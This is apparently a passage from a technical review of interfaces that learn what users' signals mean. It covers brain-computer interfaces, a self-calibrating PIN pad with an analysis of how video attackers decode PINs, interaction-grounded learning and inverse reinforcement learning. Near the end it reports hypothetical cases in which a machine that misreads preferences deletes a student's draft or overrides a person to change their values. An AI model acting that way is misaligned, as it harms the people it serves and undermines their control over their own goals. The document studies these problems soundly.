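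These results are hard to reconcile with the 2014 simulations, where calibrated systems got most of their first targets wrong unless the signals were good. In 2015, the calibrated system made hardly any mistakes even though signal quality averaged only 68%, and the self-calibrating system made more. The 2015 comparison is also imperfect, because one system was live and the other simulated, but both used the same people's signals. It does not suggest that self-calibration is more accurate. The argument for self-calibration is that people can start using the machine at once.

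Three of the eight participants had also taken part in an earlier experiment with ordinary calibration, which took them 417 trials on average. In that many moves, the self-calibrating system had already reached about eight targets for them. Iturrate and colleagues found no significant difference in classifier accuracy between the two experiments, but with only three people, a difference would have had to be very large to be significant.

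People who needed a longer calibration didn't tend to need more moves for their first self-calibrated target (the correlation was 0.02), although the researchers had expected them to. A fast first target also doesn't show that the machine has learned to interpret a person's signals well. Person 7 had the fastest one but ended with almost as many wrong targets as right ones.

Iturrate and colleagues propose starting with a few minutes of ordinary calibration, then switching to self-calibration. The first stage would let the person get used to the task and give the machine some reliable labels, and the second would follow changes in the signals. They think this might have helped the three people whose classifiers were made worse by wrong labels.

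The participants in the 2015 experiment worked under favourable conditions. They sat a metre from the screen, kept their eyes still while the cursor moved, and saved their blinks for the rest periods. Someone steering a wheelchair or a robotic arm would have other things to attend to. In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, Yasuhara and Nambu (2025) asked people to keep a ball within a marked area on a board while controlling a cursor by imagining movements. The researchers expected the extra work to weaken the error-related potentials, and they say that how such conditions affect detection is poorly understood.

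### Brain interfaces that rely on other regularities

A machine that reads a person's judgements of its moves has little besides its list of targets to help it interpret them. Some other brain-computer interfaces give the machine more structure. One is the speller that Kindermans and colleagues calibrated during use in 2012. It shows letters in rows and columns, which flash while the person concentrates on one letter. When the row or column containing that letter flashes, the brain produces a P300, a response named after its typical delay of about 300 milliseconds.

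With six rows and six columns, exactly two of the twelve flashes in a round should produce a P300, whichever letter the user wants. If the machine swapped the two labels, it would count ten P300s per round, which fits no letter. The fixed ratio therefore rules out the mirrored interpretations that cause problems for the cursor on the grid.

The speller also flashes each row and column several times before the person moves on to the next letter. If the noise in the responses is independent, averaging nine responses reduces it to a third. Repeated responses are harder to collect with the cursor, because each move takes it to a new square, where the next judgement may have a different meaning. Kindermans and colleagues also used a language model, which makes some letters more probable than others given the text so far. Iturrate and colleagues say the language model allowed the machine to go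 back and retrain its classifier.

Orsborn and colleagues, also in 2012, used an invasive interface, which records from inside the brain. Its decoder behaved randomly at first and improved during use, on the assumption that the person was trying to move straight to the target. The machine had access to the target, so the method is closer to indirect calibration than to self-calibration, although the person gains control during the process. Grizou and colleagues note that the method needed about 15 minutes to warm up.

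| Interface | Meaning of the brain signal | What the machine knows in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor on a grid | "That move was right" or "wrong" | The 25 possible targets and the right moves for each |
| P300 speller | "My letter is in this row or column", or not | One flash in six evokes the response, and some letters are more likely than others |
| Invasive control of movement | The direction the person wants to move in | The target and the straight path to it |

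Building knowledge of the task's structure into a method reduces what the machine has to learn from the signals, but ties the method to one kind of device. Iturrate and colleagues' method needs only a finite list of goals and a way to work out what the person would mean given each one. They expect it to work with other brain signals, such as those that accompany imagined movements.

At the time, most researchers were trying to shorten calibration without removing it. Some started a new user with a classifier trained on other people's signals, and others generated artificial training examples from a small number of real ones. These methods don't need a list of goals, but they need other people's data or at least a short session with the new user.

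### Entering a PIN on unmarked buttons

McConkey and colleagues compared an ordinary keypad, the coloured PIN pad and the version with unmarked buttons. Their 24 participants, aged 18 to 24, entered PINs with each method on three occasions, the second a week after the first and the third two weeks after that. On the first day, they also tried to work out other people's PINs from videos they could pause and rewind.

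| Method | Average time to enter a PIN | PINs entered wrongly | Usability score on day 21 | Digits decoded per minute by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary keypad | 1.4 seconds | 4.0% | 96 | 71 |
| Two coloured buttons | 24.2 seconds | 1.9% | 80 | 1.03 |
| Nine unmarked buttons | 38.0 seconds | 3.8% | 58 | 0.12 |

The usability scores come from a standard questionnaire on which 68 is about average. The differences in error rates are not statistically significant. McConkey and colleagues attribute the ordinary keypad's high error rate to participants who treated the test as a race.

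Leaving the buttons unmarked added about 14 seconds per PIN. On the coloured pad, a PIN takes 13.6 presses on average if the machine stops as soon as it can, which works out at about 1.8 seconds per press. At that pace, 14 seconds is about eight extra presses. Each new button adds about one press, as calculated earlier, so extra presses could plausibly explain the delay for people who use most of the pad. People who use only two or three buttons probably spend much of the extra time remembering which colours they chose.

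People got faster with practice, entering 6.3 digits per minute on the first day, 7.5 after a week and 7.9 on day 21. The usability score rose from 52 to 58. Many participants started with all nine buttons before settling on two or three. In 2014, Grizou and colleagues had asked whether people would want an open-ended choice of signals. On the PIN pad, at least, most people seem to have given up that choice to enter digits faster.

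McConkey and colleagues present self-calibration as a way to adapt an interface to someone's sensory or motor impairments, but their participants were young and nearly all very comfortable with phones, so the study provides little evidence about the people with the most to gain. The participants also always used the three methods in the same order, so they had just practised with the coloured buttons when they came to the unmarked ones.

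### How well the unmarked buttons protect a PIN

Only two of the 24 attackers decoded any digits in five minutes with the videos of the unmarked pad, and they got one or two each. McConkey and colleagues therefore gave seven of the participants an hour, which produced the rate of 0.12 digits per minute. The rate for coloured buttons comes from a three-minute test with all participants, so the comparison isn't exact, but the test conditions alone are unlikely to explain a more than eightfold difference.

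Decoding a four-digit PIN at 0.12 digits per minute takes about 33 minutes. McConkey and colleagues give 41 minutes, apparently by multiplying the 38-second entry time by 65.9, the ratio of entry speed to decoding speed. But that ratio uses the entry speed of day 21, at which entering a PIN takes only about 30 seconds.

These figures measure how long a person with a video takes to infer the PIN, and a computer would be much faster. As with the coloured pad, a camera can record everything the machine uses, so an attacker's program could run the same elimination and find the PIN as soon as the pad does. To keep the PIN secret from such a program, the person would need something the camera can't see. McConkey and colleagues suggest special glasses that reveal the colours of the digits only to the wearer.

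McConkey and colleagues recommend the unmarked pad only for occasional use with sensitive applications such as banking, if at all. Other defences against onlookers are faster. SwiPIN, which combines colours with gestures on a touchscreen, took an average of 3.7 seconds per PIN, according to its developers. McConkey and colleagues chose the PIN task mainly because it lets people experience self-calibration, and they say it is still unclear what everyday use the method could have. Grizou had been asking readers to suggest uses since 2019.

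### People who have to work out each other's signals

The attackers in the PIN study had the same problem as the machine. McConkey and colleagues observed and interviewed them, and found that most wrote down which digits were in each colour group at every press. When someone in the video pressed the same button several times, these attackers looked for a digit that had stayed in one colour group throughout. That group gave them the button's colour, which they used to work out the other buttons' colours and the rest of the PIN.

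This strategy applies the consistency rule to one button at a time. The participants had seen a short video on using the pad, so they knew that each person chose their own colours. Their strategy was less thorough than the machine's, which compares all ten digits on all the buttons at once. A person with pencil and paper does better to start with the button that appears most often, because wrong digits show up soonest there.

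An attacker can only watch, but two people trying to cooperate can also change how they signal when the other seems confused. Grizou's thesis, *Learning from unlabeled interaction frames*, introduced an experiment to study this. Two people with different roles have to complete a task together, and the experimenters restrict how they can communicate so that they can't rely on an existing language. The experimenters can then use the record of what each person did to see how a shared way of communicating develops.

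In the experiments with brain signals and PINs, the machine knew the interaction protocol in advance. Every brain response was a judgement of the cursor's last move, and every press on the PIN pad gave the colour of a digit. Grizou also reports extending the method to machines that consider several possible protocols. The pairs in the thesis experiment have to invent and agree on a protocol, so a new signal might be a judgement, an instruction or an attempt to correct a misunderstanding.

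## Learning the mapping without a list of possible goals

A PIN pad has ten possible digits and the brain-controlled grid has 25 possible squares, but someone steering a prosthetic arm could want almost anything. No engineer can list every goal and what the person would mean if they had that goal. Without that list, the machine has no hypothetical labellings to compare, so it needs another way to connect unfamiliar signals with what the person wants.

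### Interfaces that respond clearly to commands

In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) describe a machine that looks for an interface through which a person's commands have clear effects, without inferring what the person wants. The person can then use the interface for whatever they like. The main assumption is that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive.

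They score interfaces by mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a command *X* and its result *Y*,

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

The entropy *H*(*X*) is the average number of bits needed to identify the command. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average number still needed after seeing the result.

Suppose a person presses buttons A and B equally often, and each press moves a cursor one step left or right. Identifying which button was pressed takes one bit. The table shows how much of that bit an observer could recover from the movement under four interfaces.

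| Interface | Chance of moving left after A | Chance of moving left after B | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is left, B is right | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| A is right, B is left | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| A is usually left, B usually right | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| The buttons have no effect | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

Reversing the directions doesn't change the score, because the movement still reveals which button the person pressed. Even if the person expected A to mean left, the score gives the machine no reason to prefer that interface to its mirror image. A keyboard with scrambled keys also scores as well as an ordinary one if people press the keys equally often.

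Reddy and colleagues therefore add a term for the information that passes from the world to the person. If *s* is the state before the command *x*, and *s*′ the state after it, the total is

*I*(*s*; *x*) + *I*(*x*; *s*′ | *s*) = *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* | *s*, *s*′).

The first term is high when people use many different commands overall but respond predictably to each state. Confused people respond unpredictably, which lowers it. Over a single step, however, the exact score doesn't penalise an interface for confusing people, because the same unpredictability, *H*(*x* | *s*), raises the second term by an equal amount. If every button reliably produces its own movement, the score is *H*(*x*), even for someone pressing at random.

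It can still do so indirectly. Confused users may get stuck at the edge of the screen, where several commands have the same result. The machine can also compare a command with the state many steps later, by which time an erratic user's other commands have obscured that command's effect.

To find a good interface, the machine starts with random settings and lets the person attempt the task ten times. It then trains a small neural network to distinguish real pairs of commands and state changes from shuffled ones, and uses the network's performance on held-out data to estimate the mutual information between commands and state changes. An optimiser fits a curve to the estimates so far and proposes new settings.

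### A rotated mouse and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues first scored interfaces from earlier studies by mutual information, using 540,000 recorded steps. In those studies, people had used their eyes to type or control a simulated robot arm, or had used a keyboard to play Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. In all five datasets, people performed best with the interface that had the highest mutual information. The rank correlation between score and performance averaged 0.43.

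In one of the Lunar Lander datasets, the relationship between the score and the players' true results was initially the reverse of what it should have been. A software assistant had prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, so the commands had less effect on the next moment but more on the rest of the game. The score became useful once the researchers compared each command with the end of the game. They discovered this from the players' true results, which a machine in ordinary use wouldn't have. They consider the need to choose the interval between a command and the outcome it is compared with to be the method's main limitation.

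Next, 12 people moved a cursor to targets with a mouse whose directions the machine had rotated by an unknown angle. In less than 30 minutes, the machine found settings that worked much better than random ones. Mutual information and performance had a rank correlation of 0.87. For most people, the machine settled on an angle near 0° or 180°, which means an ordinary mouse or a reversed one.

People also had more practice with the adaptive interface, making up to 300 attempts with it and only 50 with random interfaces. Reddy and colleagues varied which came first, but that doesn't equalise the amount of practice. In the questionnaire, people agreed much more strongly that the system improved over time when it was adaptive (5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.3 for random interfaces). They rated their sense of control at 4.9 with the adaptive interface and 4.1 with random ones, which was not a significant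 difference.

The last test had one participant, the first author, who played Lunar Lander with hand gestures in front of a webcam. After 200 games, he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. The interface had eight adjustable numbers, the most in any of these tests, and a prosthetic arm would probably need many more.

### A hidden reward behind the signal

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) keeps the idea that a person judges what the machine does, but drops the list of goals. In one example, a person thinks of a number and the machine receives a recording of their brain activity. The machine then displays a number and receives a second recording, this time of the person's reaction. It can't interpret either recording at first, so it has to learn a rule for choosing numbers and a decoder for reactions at the same time.

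They assume that each reaction depends only on a hidden reward, which is 1 if the person is satisfied and 0 if not. A satisfied person therefore reacts the same way whatever the number was. This is a version of the consistency assumption in which "satisfied" and "not satisfied" are the only meanings.

The decoder gives every reaction a score between 0 and 1. The machine looks for the rule and decoder that make its own behaviour score as far as possible above random behaviour. If *V* is the rule's true success rate and *V*₀ the success rate of random moves, that difference equals

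(*V* − *V*₀) · Δ,

where Δ is the decoder's average score for satisfied reactions minus its average for dissatisfied ones. The machine never observes *V* or Δ separately, but it can measure their combined effect from the decoded scores.

A machine that reads every reaction backwards has a negative Δ. It will look for a rule that displeases the person, so *V* − *V*₀ is negative too, and the product is positive. The second assumption, that random behaviour does badly, prevents this mistake. Suppose one of ten numbers is right each time:

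| Number of possible moves | Always right, reactions read correctly | Always wrong, reactions read backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 | (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1 |
| 2 | (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 | (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 |

With ten moves, behaviour can be better than random by a much larger margin than it can be worse. The method fails with two moves because the correct reading and its mirror image score the same.

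In the experiment, the machine had to name handwritten digits. It received a picture of a handwritten 1 after a right answer and a picture of a handwritten 0 after a wrong one, but was not given the meaning of either. After 60,000 examples, it named 82% of digits correctly. A similar learner that received the reward directly reached 86%, and one trained on the correct answers reached 91%.

The machine could have solved this task by first clustering the reactions. Xie and colleagues describe another task that can't be solved that way. A right answer produces a picture of one digit, say a 4, and a wrong answer produces any of the other nine. If the machine guesses at random, it is right a tenth of the time, so all ten digits turn up equally often whichever one means "right". The machine therefore can't tell from the pictures alone which digit that is. It has to relate the pictures to what it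 did in each situation.

Sixty thousand examples is far more than the 10 to 20 taps that identify a digit on the blank square. The PIN pad starts with ten candidate labellings, whereas this machine has to learn what to do with every kind of picture.

### Reactions that also contain the machine's move

A brain recording made after the machine displays a 7 contains a response to seeing the 7 as well as a judgement of it. The first method doesn't work when the two are mixed. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 271 classification tasks in which the feedback included the machine's answer, and the method was right only 16% of the time. Always giving the same answer would have been right 25% of the time.

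Their solution is to learn a separate decoder for each move. If we look only at the occasions when the machine displayed a 7, the display was always the same, so it can't explain why the person's reactions varied. Under the paper's assumptions, only the match between the 7 and the imagined number connects the first recording with the reaction. The machine looks for a predictor *f* of satisfaction from the first recording and a decoder *ψ* of the reaction that vary together as much as possible. In symbols, it maximises the covariance

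E[*f* · *ψ*] − E[*f*] · E[*ψ*].

Reversing both *f* and *ψ* leaves the covariance unchanged. To choose between the two readings, the machine again uses an assumption about random behaviour, this time a separate one for each move. For instance, it assumes that a 7 displayed at random is wrong more than half the time.

Accuracy on the 271 tasks rose to 36%, compared with 58% for a learner that received the reward directly. On the 83 largest datasets, it reached 50%. The researchers also used a simulator that drew on real recordings to generate brain scans of someone imagining a 7, 8 or 9. The new method identified 89% of the numbers with 1% noise and 64% with 10% noise, while the old one stayed at the chance level of about a third.

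### People with opposite habits

Both methods assume that everyone reacts in the same way. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) lets reactions differ between people, as long as each person reacts in the same way to everything they like. The machine predicts its earlier move from the person's reaction.

This works because satisfaction usually narrows down the possible moves more than dissatisfaction does. Suppose a machine picks one of five moves at random. The best move satisfies the person 90% of the time, and each of the others does so 10% of the time.

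| Hidden reward | Probability that the machine made the best move | Probability of each other move |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 69% | 8% |
| Not satisfied | 3% | 24% |

Before the reaction, each move had a probability of 20%. A reaction that raises one move's probability to 69% must express satisfaction, whether the person said "yes", "no" or "dog". Maghakian and colleagues count a reaction as a sign of satisfaction if it more than doubles the probability of the move the machine made. In a simulation with 100 users and 100 words, half the users meant the opposite of what the other half meant by the same words. The machine separated both the two groups of users and the two groups of words.

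On a real image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users, the method increased dislikes by about 34% relative to the existing system. People ignore most pictures, so strong dislike can be as rare as strong approval and just as specific to particular pictures. Maghakian and colleagues added indifference as a third state and specified that certain reactions were definitely negative. The resulting system performed about as well as the existing one, which used a reward that engineers had designed by hand, but it required someone to label some of the reactions first.

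### Noise, guarantees and longer conversations

Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, use mutual information to cope with noisy reactions. They look for a decoded reward that depends on the situation and the machine's move and that, once known, leaves as little connection as possible between these and the reaction. This did better than the original method in their tests with noisy reactions. Swapping the reward's two values changes neither the dependence nor the remaining connection, so something else must determine which value is good.

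For people with different habits, *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gave the first proof that a machine's average loss per round, compared with always following the best rule, shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

All these methods require a reaction after every move. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026), Zhang, Luo and colleagues extend the approach to conversations and other tasks where the person reacts only at the end. They assume the reaction depends on the person's circumstances, the final state and the hidden reward, but not on how the machine reached that state. The machine first learns to reach each possible final state, then tries random last moves there to learn what the reactions mean.

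In a three-step simulation, the reaction equalled the reward in 70% of episodes and was its opposite in the other 30%. The machine had access to which kind of episode it was in, but had no information that the reaction's meaning was reversed in one kind. After 40,000 episodes its success rate was close to 70%, and the best possible was 72.9%. In a second test, on about 3,700 restaurant and film bookings, it learned to ask a clarifying question and then make the right booking, and succeeded 95% of the time.

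The method can't work out the value of a state where every action is equally good or bad. When a chatbot reaches such a state, the person's reactions give no information about which reply it chose, so it can't tell whether the person is always pleased there or never. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the designer to supply the value of these states, for example zero for a conversation that ends in "I don't know".

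### Unknown instructions and familiar feedback

A robot can also learn what unfamiliar signals mean by comparing them with feedback it can already interpret. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) built a system called TICS for a robot that receives a programmed reward, a teacher's "right" and "wrong", or both. The teacher also uses gestures to tell the robot what to do next. The robot treats the gestures as instructions but has to learn which move each one stands for.

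Suppose a teacher points in the same way at three junctions of a maze. At the first, the robot turns left and the teacher approves. TICS then increases its preference for left at that junction and, by the same amount, its preference for left as the meaning of the gesture. This makes the robot more likely to try left first at the other two junctions, and what it learns there also changes its interpretation of the gesture.

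The system has four parts, which give it its name. The task model learns the best move in each state. The instruction model keeps a probability for each possible meaning of each gesture. The contingency model counts which gestures the teacher has made in which states, so that the teacher needn't repeat them and an occasional mistake does little harm. The shaping component follows whichever of the task and instruction models has the bigger gap between its first and second choices.

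Najar and colleagues ran each simulation 1,000 times with an ideal teacher. The table shows how many steps it took for 99% of the successful runs to learn the task.

| Task | What the robot already understands | Without gestures | With gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting objects | "Right" and "wrong" | 503 | 103 |
| Maze | "Right" and "wrong" | 393 | 39 |
| Sorting objects | Programmed reward | 2,476 | 1,298 |
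| Maze | Programmed reward | About 25,000 | 3,011 |

All the sorting runs with gestures found the shortest solution, but 716 of the 1,000 runs with only a programmed reward never did. When the robot misread up to 30% of the gestures, they still helped in most runs.

In many places in the maze, two moves were equally good, and a robot that learned from the programmed reward sometimes settled on a different one from the teacher. If the teacher pointed up and the robot had learned to go right, it took the gesture to mean "go right". When the teacher gave gestures in only half the states, the robot needed about 67,000 steps, far more than with no gestures. The problem disappeared in a simplified maze with one best move in each place. It also disappeared in the original maze when the teacher could tell the robot whether a move was correct or incorrect, because that showed the robot which of the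 two good moves the teacher meant.

TICS can work without a list of goals because the robot could eventually learn the task from the reward or feedback alone. The gestures make learning faster. If the robot understands none of a person's signals at the start, that person can't use TICS unless an engineer has already programmed the goal.

### Conventions learned from other people

Language and vision models trained on large collections of text, pictures and video have learned what people usually mean by a nod, a raised thumb or the word "stop". A machine that uses such a model to interpret a new user is applying other people's conventions rather than inferring a new mapping, much like the brain-computer interfaces that start with a classifier trained on earlier users.

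Users can also explain a private code in ordinary language, for instance by typing that "dog" means yes. This is direct calibration, like painting the buttons on the PIN pad. The machine infers a new mapping only if it learns that "dog" means yes from how the person uses the word.

A machine can use a convention as the starting probability for its inference. Suppose it is 99% sure that a nod means "correct", but the person steering a cursor towards one of two opposite corners nods to mean "wrong". If every move is right for one corner and wrong for the other, the nods fit both meanings equally well, each with a different corner as the target. The machine therefore stays 99% sure and goes to the wrong corner, however often the person nods.

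The machine can correct itself if it makes moves that are wrong for both corners. Suppose people misjudge one move in ten. Each nod at such a move then makes the unusual reading nine times more likely relative to the usual one. After two nods, the usual reading is still slightly more likely. After three, the probability that this person nods for "wrong" is 88%. For people who do follow the convention, the machine would interpret nods correctly from the start.

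A good test of whether a system infers mappings would therefore include people who reverse a common gesture or make up their own, because a system could succeed with ordinary gestures by relying entirely on convention. Feedback in natural language can also be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues (2025) proved guarantees for learning from such feedback, but only by assuming a reliable way to verify that feedback.

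### When the user adapts too

The participants with the rotated mouse were learning as well. In the appendix to *First Contact*, most of them describe estimating the angle and steering to compensate. Two of the 12 wrote that some angles were easier or harder than others. One of them handled a reversed mouse by moving it the opposite way from usual, and wrote of a quarter turn, "If it was 90, it was the hardest." This helps explain why the machine so often settled on 0° or 180°. The result reflects which rotations people can learn quickly as well as which one they expected.

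When a person learns while using the machine, the assumption that the mapping stays fixed no longer holds. A person who moves the mouse left to send the cursor left may move it right a minute later for the same purpose. A self-calibrating machine that pooled data from both periods would have opposite signals for the same meaning, and could reject the right goal.

The person and the machine can also interfere with each other when both adapt. Suppose a cursor moves the wrong way because they have opposite ideas of what the buttons mean. They will agree if only one of them switches, but if both switch, they will still disagree, and this could repeat forever. If each switches with probability one half after every failure, exactly one of them switches half the time, and they agree after two attempts on average.

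The machine with the rotated mouse partly avoided this by keeping each interface fixed for ten attempts. People improved over those attempts, and they improved faster and performed better by the end with interfaces the machine was optimising than with random ones. But they had to start learning again with each new interface. One participant reported losing focus after an easy block and finding the next difficult one harder. A machine that evaluates an interface after ten attempts may therefore reject one that would have been excellent after a hundred.

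People may also help by changing their signals to make themselves easier to understand. Xie and colleagues left this possibility for later work. Their method assumes that the source of the reactions doesn't change, but a cooperative person could notice the machine's mistakes and exaggerate the difference between "yes" and "no".

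## Inferring goals when the link from goals to behaviour is unknown

People also reveal what they want when they aren't signalling to anyone. A driver who turns into a hospital car park probably wants to get to the hospital. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes this inference systematic. It starts with a person's behaviour and searches for the reward function, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward.

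Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents reward functions for learning a task.

Ng and Russell assumed that the person behaves optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result: a way of behaving, π, is optimal for a reward function *R* exactly when

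*P*_π *V* ≥ *P*ₐ *V* for every action *a*, with *V* = (*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹ *R*.

Here *V* lists the value of each state, meaning the total reward the person can expect from there on. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The matrices *P*_π and *P*ₐ hold the probabilities of reaching each next state under the person's choice and under action *a*, respectively. So the person's choice must lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would.

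Many reward functions pass this test. If *R* is zero everywhere, *V* is zero too, so both sides are equal and any behaviour counts as optimal. Ng and Russell therefore proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour scores clearly higher than the alternatives.

### Better actions are more likely

Real people make mistakes, so most later work assumes that they are noisily rational: they usually choose well, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If *Q*(*a*) is the value of taking action *a* and then continuing sensibly, the model is

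*P*(*a*) = *e*^(β*Q*(*a*)) / ∑ *e*^(β*Q*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions *b*, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one.

Suppose the left-hand road at a junction is worth 3 to someone and the right-hand road is worth 2. They go left 50% of the time when β = 0, 73% when β = 1 and 99% when β = 5.

The machine works backwards from the person's choices. If the person goes left 73 times out of 100, the logarithm of the odds, ln(73/27), is about 1, so β times the difference in value is about 1. The machine can't tell a careful person with a mild preference from a careless one with a strong preference, but it learns which road they prefer.

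An observer can use the same formula to distinguish between goals. Say a person is in a corridor with a door at each end, and a step towards the door they want is worth 1 more than a step away from it. With β = 2, they step towards that door 88% of the time. One step to the left multiplies the odds that they want the left door by 7.4, and three steps to the left multiply them by about 400.

### The planner takes the place of the protocol and the mapping

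The walk in the corridor counts as evidence because the machine assumes that people tend to walk towards what they want. That assumption is a planner *p*, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour:

π = *p*(*R*).

In self-calibration, the interaction protocol and the action-to-meaning mapping do this job together.

| | Self-calibration | Standard IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown goal | An intent from a list | A reward function |
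| Link from goal to action | Protocol, then mapping | Planner |
| What the machine assumes about the link | It knows the protocol but not the mapping | It knows the whole planner |
| Context | Colours on the screen, or the robot's last move | The state the person is in and where each action leads |

Standard IRL is therefore closer to the PIN pad with coloured buttons than to the unmarked one, and assuming the wrong planner has much the same effect as putting the wrong colours on the buttons. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine that accounts for how people underestimate the time work takes can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. A machine that attributes the late nights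 to a preference for immediate pleasures might infer that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

So it would be useful to treat the planner as self-calibration treats the mapping, and infer it together with the goal.

### Every reward function fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that when the link between a person's goals and behaviour is unknown, the goals cannot be inferred from the behaviour without further assumptions. Even knowing what the person would do in every situation is not enough, because for any reward function there is a planner that would turn it into exactly that behaviour.

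| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: behaves this way whatever the reward function | 0 for everything |
| Human: has ordinary abilities and biases | What the person really wants |

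All four rows predict the same actions, so no observation favours one over another. If the machine acts on the wrong row, the person may get something they don't want. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the evidence.

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. In any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward function gives the person's behaviour, so the pair can't be much simpler than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each pair in the first three rows of the table consists of such a program plus a few lines of code, so it is very close to the minimum length.

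The human row probably needs a longer program, because it also has to specify where the person's actions fall short of their wishes, and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include many such details. This step is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable account of a person.

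A simpler argument doesn't need the conjecture. If a planner *p* and a reward function *R* explain someone's behaviour, so do their negatives, −*p* and −*R*. A person who wanted −*R*, but planned for every goal as *p* would plan for its opposite, would act identically. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens the program, so even if a preference for simple explanations led the machine to the human row, it wouldn't determine whether the person wanted *R* or −*R*.

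The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and the right answer would be the shortest program in a suitable language. But we would have to know the right answer to choose that language. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem either.

### Why simplicity works on the PIN pad

Simplicity identified the right digit on the touch square but fails here, which may seem odd because the person's rule is simple. Suppose someone presses two unmarked buttons 100 times while thinking of a 3. Listing the presses would take 100 bits. Given the screens, the rule "left when the 3 is yellow, right when it is grey" reproduces the whole list in only log₂ 10 + 1, or about 4.3 bits, so a preference for simplicity will find it quickly.

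Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises one step later, after the machine has found the rule that describes the button presses. The person might follow that rule because they want a 3, because they have no goal and simply like to follow the colour of the 3, or because they want any digit except 3 and are hopeless at using the pad. The same rule describes the presses in each case. The protocol excludes the last two explanations by specifying that people report the colour of the digit they want. The machine therefore uses simplicity to find the rule but relies on the protocol to identify which part of the rule is the goal.

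The list of goals helps too. Suppose someone who wants to enter a 3 always reports the wrong colour for their digit. With unmarked buttons, that looks exactly like reporting the right colour with the buttons swapped, so the machine still enters a 3. Reversing the planner doesn't cause an error here because "anything but 3" isn't on the list. In IRL, however, −*R* is normally on the list whenever *R* is.

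The pad can also choose its screens so that no digit mirrors another for long, as described earlier. Changing the context can't separate *R* from −*R* this way, because the reversed planner reverses its choices in every context.

### Human values meet few of these conditions

In narrow tasks, a designer can list the possible goals, such as a few dozen likely destinations for a navigation system or the objects someone might be reaching for near a robot. But nobody has a list of everything a person might value, and a list that left out something important would lead to the errors described earlier for missing targets.

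People also have no agreed protocol for turning values into behaviour. They act to achieve things, mostly without an observer in mind. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements about which actions are mistakes vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

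A machine can partly choose the context, for instance by offering someone different choices. But changing people's circumstances may also change the people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that can override a person's behaviour to make them pursue something else. If the machine assigns even a small probability to the new values then being the person's real ones, and those values are easy enough to satisfy, overriding the person can have a higher expected reward than not doing so.

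Human values therefore don't provide the structure that makes the PIN task solvable. Researchers have tried to supply some of it by making assumptions about the planner or by choosing what the person has to do.

### Learning a planner from several tasks

Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which prevents the machine from attributing a new bias to the person for every action. The assumption still allows the reversed planner, since a person could be consistently anti-rational.

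They tried two ways of ruling that out. In the first, they gave the machine the person's reward function for some tasks, so that it could learn the planner from those tasks and apply it to others. This is calibration again, except that the machine learns the planner instead of the mapping. In the second, they gave the machine no reward functions but assumed that the person is close to optimal. The machine trains a neural network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the reward functions together to fit the person's behaviour.

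The simulated people moved around random 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that were good or bad to stand on. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others were too confident or too cautious about slipping. Each kind had a reliable and a noisy version, making twelve in total, including the optimal planners. The machine was given 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then planned with the inferred reward functions and measured how much of the best possible true reward those plans earned.

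| How the machine got its planner | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed that the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, without that start | 2.6% |

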